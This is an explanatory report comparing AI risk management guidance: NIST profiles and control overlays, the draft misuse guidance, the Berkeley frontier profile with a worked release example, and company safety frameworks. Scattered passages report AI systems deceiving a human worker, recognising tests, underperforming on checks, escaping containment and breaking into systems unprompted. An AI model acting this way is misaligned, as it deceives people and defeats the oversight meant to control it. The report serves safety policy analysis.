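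But verbal descriptions of risk, like capability thresholds, still contain a judgement about probability, and they leave it vague. One manager may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 while another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000. Four reassuring arguments can also sound stronger together than they are if they share a weakness. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and the mistake in their own count of attempted attacks supports this argument.

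Numbers are worth using, but mainly to compare options. In the ransomware model, suppose better backups halved the chance that a gang can spread through a company's network. The expected damage would also halve, whether there are 10 gangs or 40, so a government could compare this measure with others without knowing the total damage. Such comparisons are much less sensitive to bad data than a claim that the total risk is below some limit. They still cannot help with an attack that nobody has thought to model.

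## Profiles, overlays and control catalogues

When a general framework is too broad for a particular industry or technology, NIST's usual remedy is a profile. The AI RMF defines use-case profiles as "implementations of the AI RMF functions, categories, and subcategories" for a particular context or use, "based on the requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". A hiring profile, for example, would explain what each of the framework's outcomes means for a company that screens job applications. Where the general text calls for measuring bias, the profile might specify the 80% ratio and how often the company should recalculate it.

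NIST also describes temporal and cross-sectoral profiles. A temporal profile compares an organisation's current risk management with a target. The retailer might record that nobody retests its tool when the supplier updates the model, set a goal of retesting within a week, and work to close the gap. A cross-sectoral profile covers something that many industries use, such as language models or cloud services.

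NIST defines use-case profiles so that the framework's user sets the risk tolerance, as in the AI RMF itself. Two frontier developers could therefore follow the same profile and accept very different risks. If NIST instead wrote a single limit into the profile, it would be doing much of a regulator's job, and companies could still ignore the limit.

### Documents that resemble profiles

Several other kinds of document add detail to a framework or stand beside one.

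| Document | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A framework's outcomes, selected, ranked or explained for one setting | A hiring profile of the AI RMF |
| Control catalogue | A long list of specific measures for many kinds of system | NIST's SP 800-53 |
| Overlay | Controls from a catalogue, selected and adjusted for one setting | NIST's planned overlays for AI agents |
| Mapping | A table showing which items in one document correspond to items in another | Company commitments matched to AI RMF subcategories |
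| Free-standing standard | Its own requirements in its own structure | ISO/IEC 42001 |

A profile describes outcomes, while an overlay specifies measures. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about its overlays for AI, explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

A mapping between two documents saves work for a company that already follows one of them. It can also reveal gaps, as it did when Ee and colleagues compared the White House commitments with the AI RMF, but it cannot supply a measure that both documents lack.

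### How cybersecurity guidance fits together

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, nine years before the AI RMF, and used the same pattern of functions, categories and subcategories for both. It has since produced "community profiles" of the Cybersecurity Framework for sectors including manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, and has drafted one for election infrastructure.

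These profiles can be quite specific. The manufacturing profile links the framework's outcomes to a factory's goals, including worker safety, and varies its guidance by whether a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The election profile ranks outcomes by their importance to tasks such as maintaining the voter register. The format therefore allows ranking, so when NIST leaves risks unranked in a profile, it does so by choice.

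Organisations can choose specific measures from SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls in 20 families. Few systems need all of them, so NIST provides three starting selections, called baselines. These range from about 150 controls for systems where a breach would do limited damage to about 370 where the damage would be severe.

NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against attackers with the skill and patience of a foreign intelligence service. It adds stricter requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. One is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a critical action. SP 800-53 also lists dual authorisation, but none of the three baselines includes it. A frontier developer could apply the rule to copying model weights, so that a spy would have to recruit two employees instead of one.

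### From an outcome to a control

Under one subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework, an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. This applies equally to a bakery with two laptops and a company with 100,000 servers, and the subcategory does not specify how either should do it.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile adapts the outcome to AI. According to a summary of the draft on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, organisations should consider issuing AI systems their own identities and credentials. If an AI agent logs in with an employee's password, the company can't tell from its records which of them opened a file, and it can't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee too.

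One control in SP 800-53 covers the management of passwords, keys and other credentials. It requires the organisation to replace them at regular intervals but leaves the length of the interval blank, and an overlay could fill it in. If an overlay for AI agents set the interval at one hour, where a company had previously used 90 days, a credential stolen at a random moment would work for about 30 more minutes on average instead of 45 days. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommends short-lived credentials for AI agents under test.

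An auditor can now check compliance in minutes, because the only question is whether the credential expires within an hour. The original outcome had no criterion this definite.

Security engineers can write controls like this because they broadly agree on what good protection looks like, and because NIST designed SP 800-53 to protect computer systems and the information on them. Its controls cover the theft of model weights fairly well, but they don't cover a paying customer who persuades a model to explain how to grow a pathogen without breaking into anything. In 2023, Ee and colleagues called for a separate catalogue of safety and security controls for frontier AI.

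### NIST's supplements for AI

NIST has published or begun four main supplements that bear on frontier models, and only the Generative AI Profile is final.

| Supplement | Main audience | Risks covered | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI | Twelve, from weapons to copyright | About 200 suggested actions | Final, July 2024 |
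| Guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) | Original developers of very capable models | Deliberate misuse that threatens public safety | Seven objectives, with practices and records for each | Second draft, January 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Organisations that use the Cybersecurity Framework | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | Advice on AI and a priority level for each outcome | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
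| Critical infrastructure profile | Operators of essential services, such as power grids | Unreliable or insecure AI in those services | No guidance yet | Concept note, April 2026 |

### Weapons in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) is a cross-sectoral profile in the strict sense, because it attaches suggested actions to the AI RMF's own subcategories. The profile labels each action with the risks it addresses.

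One of the twelve risks is that a model could ease access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) addressed this category in comments on the draft. The final version lists the risks alphabetically, so CBRN comes first, followed by confabulation, NIST's term for a model's confident false statements.

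NIST does not rank the twelve risks. The labels make it easy for a frontier developer to find the actions that concern weapons, but the profile contains no instruction to take those actions before the ones on copyright.

NIST advises organisations to set minimum criteria for performance or assurance and to use them when deciding whether to deploy a system. It also advises them to plan, before developing highly capable models, how they will periodically test for abilities related to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Both suggestions go further than the AI RMF, but NIST does not specify a score, level of assistance or probability at which a developer should refuse to release a model.

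The advice on stopping has the same gap. Under the profile, an organisation should have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, but the organisation decides what is unacceptable. A developer could follow the whole profile and produce a useful test plan, release criteria and halting procedure while choosing every figure in them itself.

The profile also offers little guidance on loss of control. NIST limited it to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule was defensible in 2024 for a document addressed to the general public, but it is now outdated. In the passage on weapons, NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Ten months later, Anthropic released a model with stronger safeguards because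 it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help.

These shortcomings are partly due to the profile's broad audience. Its readers include shops that use a chatbot to write product descriptions, and a threshold for knowledge of pathogens would be useless to them. AI 600-1 covers a narrower range of technology than the framework it is based on, but its audience is almost as broad, and the right guidance on many of the choices frontier developers face depends on who is reading it.

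### The draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft numbered AI 800-1, is much closer to frontier guidance. The institute, then part of NIST, wrote it mainly for the original developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such tasks.

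AI 800-1 sets seven objectives of its own instead of using the AI RMF's categories, so it is not a profile. It recommends that developers identify how people might misuse the model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor actual misuse and disclose their practices. For each recommended practice, the document lists the records that would show whether a developer had followed it.

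The first objective begins before training. The developer writes **threat profiles**, each of which identifies an attacker, a harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks the model could help with. (Despite the name, these are not profiles in NIST's usual sense.) The developer then estimates likelihood and impact, counting only the marginal risk compared with tools that attackers already have. It predicts the new model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. This works well for a company that is catching up with its rivals, but the developer of the most capable model has only weaker proxies. The institute can only advise that developer to allow for the difference.

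The advice on testing is more demanding than anything in AI 600-1. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model, including by retraining it, and should compare their time and expertise with a real attacker's. If they fall short, they can compensate by giving the red team (the people who try to defeat the safeguards) extra access or an easier task. The institute also suggests a margin of safety that grows with the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

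It is also more specific about stopping. If a developer relies on keeping a model secret and learns that the risk of theft has increased, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has that risk under control. This trigger is usable because a company knows when it has discovered an intruder on its network. The wording on deployment is weaker. A developer that cannot manage the risk adequately should determine whether to modify or delay the release.

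The institute does not set a risk tolerance. A developer has to record that a deployment fell within its own tolerances, and the institute notes that an increase in expected benefits can affect those tolerances. Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, but the company that forecasts them also stands to earn the revenue, so it can use its forecast to justify accepting more risk whenever a model looks profitable.

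A larger gap is that the institute's guidance does not address models that act on their own. Its definition of a dual-use model includes one that could evade human control through deception, but the guidance covers only deliberate misuse by people and expressly excludes accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no malicious user had asked them to. The advice on security and testing would still have been relevant, but the recommended threat profiles would not have covered the incident.

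The draft has been stalled almost since it appeared. The institute opened it for comment on 15 January 2025, partly on the authority of an executive order that President Trump revoked five days later. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker, records that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final version. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Finishing AI 800-1 does not appear to be a priority.

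### The profiles for cybersecurity and infrastructure

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) adapts the Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF. It divides its advice into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The draft also assigns the framework's subcategories a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational).

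Some of the advice fits the incidents of 2026 well. Inside Privacy lists restrictions on the code that AI agents may run, new monitoring of AI systems' actions, and predefined conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy. A frontier developer could adopt all of these in its training environment. However, the typical reader is an organisation adding AI to its existing operations, such as a power company using it to balance loads. The priorities rank only cybersecurity work and offer no comparison between a cyberattack and a pandemic. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller draft for later in the year.

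The critical infrastructure profile is at a much earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out its aims in two pages and invites operators to contribute. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and then explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The document mentions requirements such as fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. NIST still listed it as a concept note at the end of September 2026.

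This profile could affect frontier developers indirectly. If enough power companies refuse to buy a model that fails unpredictably, its developer has a commercial reason to improve it. But customers push for what they need themselves, and a power company has no particular reason to ask whether a model that won't shut down its turbines could help someone make nerve gas.

### Overlays for AI security

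NIST's closest current project to a control catalogue for AI is a set of overlays on SP 800-53, which NIST (2025) announced in August with a concept paper. The overlays would cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI in January. Elsewhere, NIST's examples of predictive AI include reviewing CVs for hiring, so a retailer that uses AI this way may well get an overlay before OpenAI does. For AI developers, NIST proposes mapping SP 800-53 to a guide to secure software development for generative AI and to the draft AI 800-1, but describes the resources for this work as "pending". In January 2026, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained no overlay, only a related taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

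Even a finished set of overlays would cover only the security of AI systems, which includes protecting weights and confining agents. A frontier catalogue would also need controls on what a model can do for its legitimate users, such as filtered training data, refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and staged release. An appendix to AI 800-1 lists such measures, but only as examples, without levels of strictness like the three baselines in SP 800-53.

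### The search for an official frontier profile

As of early December 2026, no government or international standards body appears to have published a frontier profile of the AI RMF or a control catalogue for frontier AI. Several official documents come close. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was written for frontier companies ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, but it describes possible practices rather than setting a standard. The EU's Code of Practice covers the most capable models in some detail, but it is a free-standing code tied to the AI Act, not a profile of the AI RMF.

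The US government has not published some of its guidance on frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. Under an executive order from June, agencies also set a classified threshold for models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but developers can't plan around a threshold they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible.

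The most direct official acknowledgement of the gap came in October from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent, which it does not intend to make mandatory. The institute hopes that agreed best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". In the United States, the policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give NIST and other agencies six months to publish hazard levels with matching safeguards.

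Six months may be optimistic. SP 800-53 draws on decades of experience with passwords, firewalls and intruders, whereas the US institute warned in AI 800-1 that safeguards against misuse are often brittle and methods for testing them are immature. If NIST put refusal training in a catalogue today, a developer could mark it as done while users continued to get round it by rewording their requests. A useful first catalogue would therefore have to pair each control with a test of whether it works, and would probably be much shorter than SP 800-53. Controls on theft, credentials and network access could come first, because engineers already know how to check them.

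A profile is easier to write because it can rank outcomes and call for thresholds before anyone has agreed on the measures. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an unofficial profile in 2023 and have revised it since.

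## How the Berkeley profile adapts the NIST framework to catastrophic risk

The Berkeley profile is a supplement to the NIST AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models. Most of its authors are or were researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They do not speak for NIST, so the profile has only as much authority as developers, courts and regulators give it. It keeps NIST's structure of functions and subcategories but changes much of the guidance.

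### From a paper for NIST to a profile

In 2022, while NIST was drafting the AI RMF, Barrett and three colleagues assumed the agency might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk, so they drafted some themselves. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* contains proposals on four subjects: foreseeing misuse, accounting for catastrophes in risk assessments, protecting human rights, and reporting risks and incidents. They kept the proposals separate so that NIST could reject one without losing the others.

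One of the paper's proposals was a scale for rating the size of a possible harm. The authors took most of it from an existing NIST guide to risk assessment and added factors that could make a harm severe or catastrophic for society as a whole. They later wrote the profile for general-purpose AI that the paper had recommended.

Barrett (2023) reported in *Future Proof?*, an October slide presentation, that work on the profile had included several workshops, two public drafts and comments from more than 70 people. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2023. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project.

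Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, called it the first annual update in its announcement, *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The authors shifted the focus from AI systems to the models inside them and added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile. They also wrote more about models that deceive people, recognise tests or deliberately perform badly in them. The profile's most important steps hardly changed. Barrett had planned yearly updates, but version 1.1 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

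The group has since written separate guidance for AI agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the new profile, published in February, covers systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals, because model-centred guidance cannot adequately deal with them. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the profile identifies real risks, including self-replication and the evasion of oversight, but argues that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

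### Nine priority steps

In the general-purpose profile, Barrett and colleagues go through the NIST subcategories one by one, adding their own guidance, useful excerpts from other NIST documents, and further reading. They consider almost all of the AI RMF at least partly relevant to general-purpose models, but some parts much more urgent than others. They add nothing to a few subcategories, such as the one on defining a system's business value.

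The Berkeley profile sets nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it. These steps draw on 11 of NIST's 72 subcategories. The decision to proceed or stop is first in the profile's list, but the table puts it last because it comes last in the work.

| Step and subcategory | NIST's outcome | What the Berkeley profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility (Govern 2.1) | Clear, documented roles and lines of communication within the organisation | The developer takes on each task for which it has, or could develop, enough knowledge to act, or much more than its customers have |
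| Set a tolerance (Map 1.5) | A documented risk tolerance | Limits that rule out a substantial probability of severe harm without adequate safeguards, and a margin of safety |
| Foresee misuse (Map 1.1) | An understanding of the system's purposes, users, settings and possible effects | A search for uses and misuses beyond the intended ones, such as help with weapons or disinformation |
| Look for severe harm (Map 5.1) | An estimate of the likelihood and size of each effect | A check for factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic |
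| Test the model (Measure 1.1) | Methods of measurement, starting with the most significant risks | Red teams that look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, with help from independent testers |
| Track what nobody can measure (Measure 3.2) | Consideration of ways to track risks that are hard to assess | A register of such risks, even if staff can describe them only in words |
| Reduce the risks (Manage 1.3, with 2.3 and 2.4) | Planned responses to high-priority risks, and ways to deal with new risks and switch systems off | Banned uses, gradual increases in computing power, staged release and emergency shutdown |
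| Report the risks (Govern 4.2) | Documentation and communication of risks and effects | Reports on severe risks to customers, regulators and the public, without details that would help an attacker |
| Proceed or stop (Manage 1.1) | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | A decision at each major stage that takes all the other steps into account |

Some of these additions only supply detail, but others change a subcategory's purpose. NIST's Govern 2.1 covers roles inside one organisation. The profile extends it to the whole supply chain and assigns each task to whoever is best able to do it. A retailer cannot test whether the model in its hiring tool could help someone make a nerve agent, so the developer has to. The retailer has to manage the risks specific to hiring and report serious faults in the model to the developer. The rule also covers knowledge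 a developer could acquire, so a developer cannot avoid a task by choosing not to learn how to do it.

The profile also adapts Manage 1.1, which covers the decision whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system. A model can achieve its purpose very well and still be too dangerous to release, so the profile makes severe risk a central part of that decision. It recommends making the decision before every major stage or investment, and considers it especially useful to reassess the risks before a new training run. The guidance also covers research models that a company never plans to offer to anyone else. This turned out to matter in 2026, when the most serious incidents at OpenAI happened during testing and training.

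### Factors that can make harm severe

Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to give weight to the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood, particularly when the harm would be irreversible. In their summary they group the causes of severe harm under six factors:

- Correlated bias and discrimination. Suppose ten employers use unrelated hiring tools, and each tool has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If the tools all run on one model and make the same mistake, it is 30%.
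- Damage to public trust or democracy, for example from large quantities of false images and text.
- Correlated failures of robustness. One flaw in a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day.
- High-impact misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The ability to manipulate or deceive people. In a test before its release, GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers had given it the goal of gaining power, but had not told it to lie.
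- Loss of understanding and control, as when a model escapes from a test environment and copies itself to another computer.

Two of the six concern correlation, and these apply much more to the developer of a widely used model than to the retailer, whose own tool affects only its applicants.

The full guidance has a longer list that also covers badly specified goals, control of robots, mass job losses, self-improvement and the ability to recognise a test. The authors expect the impact to be greater when more factors are present, especially if they interact. They give no formula for combining them, though they say a future version may include a scoring system.

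A model whose only dangerous ability is helping to create a pandemic could do far more harm than one with three milder factors, so a simple count of factors would be a poor measure of risk. The profile therefore suggests that developers follow the rating with a numerical estimate, such as the number of deaths, where they can make one.

### Following one model through the steps

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times as much computing power as its last one. In this example, the limit on increases in computing power and the hours of expert testing come from the profile, and the other figures are illustrative.

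The developer first assigns responsibility for managing risk. The profile suggests three lines of defence, in which researchers manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk team forms the second line, and internal auditors form the third. The risk team and the auditors report to the board, so the head of research cannot hide a bad result from it.

Next, the board sets its risk tolerance. It decides not to release any model that would let a biology graduate with no weapons training make a known pathogen. For a margin of safety, it picks ten difficult stages of the laboratory work and requires new safeguards as soon as a model can guide a novice through five of them.

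A team that includes engineers, lawyers, security staff and outside experts then lists foreseeable misuses and checks the model against the factors for severe harm. The team concludes that help with weapons and loss of control could both be catastrophic.

For training, the profile recommends under Manage 1.3 that developers increase computing by no more than a factor of three at a time and test the model after each increase. If the previous model used 1 unit of computing and the new one will use 10, the developer tests the new model at 3, 9 and 10 units. At 3 units the model can guide a novice through two of the stages, and at 9 units through six. The result at 9 units is past the margin of safety, so the developer stops training and builds safeguards before continuing.

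These early tests take fairly little compute if the developer can use saved copies from a single training run. If it had to train a separate model at each size, the two trial models would together need 12 units, more than the final model, and companies in a race would be tempted to skip the tests.

After training, a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. Following Anthropic, the Berkeley profile says experts will need to spend 100 hours or more with a model to learn its real abilities in one field. It also recommends testing both an early version and the final one, because later training can introduce new weaknesses. In this case, the red team makes 600 attempts and gets dangerous help in three.

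The developer also suspects that the model recognises some of the tests. The developer cannot reliably measure how much this affects the results, but under Measure 3.2 it must not drop the risk for that reason. It records the problem in its risk register, along with events that would lead to a new assessment, such as the model trying to disable a monitor.

To reduce the remaining risk, the developer plans to offer the model first to 200 organisations, through its own servers. It bans certain uses, watches for misuse, and arranges with its data centre for an emergency shutdown. It publishes its main findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, and shows the details of the three successful attacks only to auditors.

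The developer now has to decide whether to proceed, and it is considering two kinds of release. It would like to publish the model's weights eventually, but the red team removed the safeguards from a copy within a day by retraining it. Under the profile, a developer of a frontier model should not publish its weights until a limited release has revealed no substantial problems and the developer has sufficient confidence in its risk management. This developer should therefore not publish the weights yet.

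The release through the company's own servers is much harder to judge. Three successes in 600 attempts is a rate of 0.5%, so an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would expect about five successes. If monitoring cut attackers off after 20 attempts, each attacker would have roughly a 10% chance of getting any dangerous help, and that help might cover only one of the ten stages. Two boards could follow all nine steps and still disagree about whether to approve the release, depending on how cautious they are.

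### The retrospective test

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023) describes how Barrett, Newman and colleagues applied version 1.0 of the guidance to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how well each step had been fulfilled as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" when they found too little information. An appendix to the profile gives their reasons for each rating. For version 1.1, they tested the guidance on new models and published the exercise separately, as *Retrospective Test Use*.

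The testers point out two limits of the first test. They used only public information, and they applied the guidance as outsiders after the models were finished, whereas a developer would apply it during development.

Public documents are better evidence for some steps than for others. A developer's published reports show directly whether it discloses its risks, but only internal records could establish whether executives looked at a risk assessment before approving a training run.

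xAI gave users access to its Grok-1 model before publishing the weights, which fits the profile's advice on staged release. But Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety tests the company had run in between, so they could not tell whether it had followed the rest of the advice.

The "unclear" rating is sensible because it separates a lack of evidence from evidence of poor practice. The yes-or-no scores that Wang and colleagues gave companies for the White House commitments did not make this distinction.

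The test is reasonable evidence that an auditor could turn the nine steps into questions and look for answers. It is weak evidence that the steps make models safer, because none of the four developers used the profile to build their models. The same people also wrote the guidance and graded the models against it. A more informative test would have two independent teams rate the same model with access to the company's records. If one team rated a step "high" and the other "low", the wording of that step would need work.

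All four models are also several generations old, so the 2023 results cannot show how well the guidance works for models that detect signs that they are being tested or that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Gaps that the profile closes

The profile's clearest improvement on the AI RMF is giving frontier developers a starting point. A company with a small risk team can begin with 11 subcategories instead of 72. Although the profile ranks tasks, it lists dangers such as correlated bias and loss of control without ranking them, so a developer with only enough experts to study one of them properly has to decide which.

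The Berkeley profile also covers misuse thoroughly. NIST's Map 1.1 starts from the system's intended purposes, which are almost unlimited for a general-purpose model. The profile directs developers to look beyond those purposes and provides categories of misuse to start from. It also gives them a reason to reassess misuse over time, because users keep finding new abilities in a model after its release.

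The third improvement is that the profile links test results to the decision to proceed or stop. Before each major stage, a developer has to consider its test results together with its risk tolerance. The White House commitments did not tie release decisions to test results.

### Choices left to the developer

The profile contains no figure for acceptable catastrophic risk. Under Map 1.5, a developer can set limits in numbers, in words or both. Barrett and colleagues say the limits should reflect what society considers unacceptable as well as the developer's own tolerance. This is stricter than NIST's approach, but the developer still decides what society considers unacceptable.

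The Berkeley profile quotes NIST's advice to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" and adds its own wording about a "substantial probability" of harm that safeguards do not adequately reduce. The added wording is easier to apply because it does not seem to forbid all frontier development, but it may also permit more than NIST's does. For example, if a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, yet a company could argue that 1 in 1,000 is not a substantial probability.

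The profile also lists many safeguards a developer can adopt but gives no test of whether they are enough. It uses phrases such as "sufficient level of confidence," so the board in the example has to judge for itself whether the 0.5% failure rate is low enough.

Blaming Barrett and colleagues for all of this would be unfair, because university researchers have no more right than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. They describe their guidance as one small part of what is needed, and want regulators to enforce mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk.

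They also state several limitations of the profile itself:

- It does not provide all the guidance needed in particular industries, such as medicine.
- It does not cover general computer security, for which developers need another standard.
- Best practice for general-purpose models is still young, so some of the advice rests on the authors' own judgement.
- Some choices involve a trade-off between risks. Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study it and find faults, but the developer can never withdraw them.

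### Loss of control

The profile is weaker on loss of control than on misuse. In an appendix, the authors list topics on which they could not yet give usable instructions. In the 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues had put forward five further topics for later work:

1. a full set of controls;
2. ways to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's goals;
3. ways to measure how general a system is;
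4. ways to measure whether it could improve itself;
5. other technical tests of safety.

In January 2025, the list still included all five, along with several newer items, such as AI agents and models' awareness of their own situation.

Some of these gaps have become more serious. In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues wrote that too little was known about agents in practice to give much usable guidance. By late 2026, companies were using agents widely, and the separate profile for agents fills part of that gap. Barrett and colleagues also thought that models' awareness of their situation needed more study, and cited research in which all 16 models tested did better than chance on questions about it. By late 2026, models often considered that they might be in a test.

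Version 1.1 contains some useful safeguards against loss of control. It suggests that developers consider barring models from open-ended learning with live access to the web. It also recommends isolating agents with hazardous abilities, limiting their internet access, and giving AI systems only the permissions they need.

This advice might not have prevented OpenAI's incident of September 2026, because the agent got past a restriction that was already in place. The profile's section on red teams focuses on the model's abilities and weaknesses and gives much less guidance on testing whether the surrounding network would contain it.

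### Evidence that developers use it

Neither the profile nor its authors' 2023 article names a developer that has adopted the profile. Some developers of large models commented on the drafts, but this did not commit them to following the guidance. UC Berkeley's *NIST 2023 RFI on AI EO* (2024), a response to a request for information, offered version 1.0 to NIST as a resource for its work on generative AI, which is evidence of an attempt to influence official guidance but not that any company uses the profile.

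Similarities between the profile and what companies do are not good evidence of its influence either, because Barrett and colleagues based some of the advice on existing practice. The profile cites GPT-2 as an example of staged release, and OpenAI released that model in 2019, four years before version 1.0 of the profile. A company that uses red teams and releases its models gradually today may be following the profile, copying a competitor or continuing its own earlier practice.

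A company could also do most of the nine steps without having read the profile. To show that the profile made a difference, a developer would have to publish the record of a decision to delay, change or cancel a model because of one of the steps.

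## Company safety frameworks compared with risk management standards

Barrett and colleagues started from a general framework and added guidance on catastrophic risk. Frontier developers instead start their safety frameworks with a few severe dangers and ways to test for them, then borrow as much as they like from risk management standards. OpenAI, for example, credits ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as influences on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, along with METR's earlier proposal for "responsible scaling policies", which tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do.

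### From a listed hazard to a required safeguard

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a typical case. The company includes these weapons in its fixed list of hazards and sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make them. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment. For Tier 2, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so this baseline for marginal risk does not change when a competitor releases something better.

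Before release, OpenAI runs tests that it can easily repeat on many models. A low score can rule out that a model has reached the next tier. Because a high score is not proof, the company follows it with slower evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and evaluations by outside organisations. In some past cases where OpenAI still could not rule out the higher tier, it treated the model as having reached that tier.

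An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards. Under the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added more safeguards.

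### The Oxford comparison

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers led from Oxford, published the most detailed comparison of company safety frameworks with risk management standards. They compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were among the oldest and best established, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. For each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to treating risks, they noted what each set of documents covered and left out.

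The researchers gave no scores and read only published documents. They acknowledge several times that a company may do things internally that its framework does not mention. Seventeen days before they published, Google DeepMind replaced the version of its framework that they had studied. Some of the researchers also had a prior interest in combining the two traditions. Simeon Campos, for instance, had already co-written *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which proposes doing so.

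### What the companies' documents add

The most useful addition is probably the early-warning trigger, a quick test used to decide when a model needs a thorough study. Microsoft looks for "leading indicators" of a dangerous ability and studies the model in depth only if it finds them. Suppose a company produces 20 versions of a model in a year, and a thorough study of one version's biological abilities takes six weeks. Studying all 20 would take 120 weeks of work, but if a one-day test clears 16, the thorough studies take only 24 weeks. Guide 51 has detailed advice on risk analysis but nothing on this kind of preliminary check. The saving depends on the quick test being reliable, however, because a model that deliberately does badly on it would pass and not be studied further.

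Google DeepMind's framework covers testing a model with tools, such as a program that lets it run code and try again, so that the results better reflect what people will build with the model. Ziosi and colleagues had not seen this practice in AI risk management standards. OpenAI has since gone further by treating any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better.

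The companies also had rules for reporting serious incidents and for having outsiders test models or attack their safeguards. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting, and outside testing seldom appears in risk management standards. Airlines and makers of medical devices have reported serious incidents for decades, mostly because the law requires it. There was therefore little need for a general standard to repeat the duty, but an AI company that relied on the general standards alone would have missed it.

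### What the standards add

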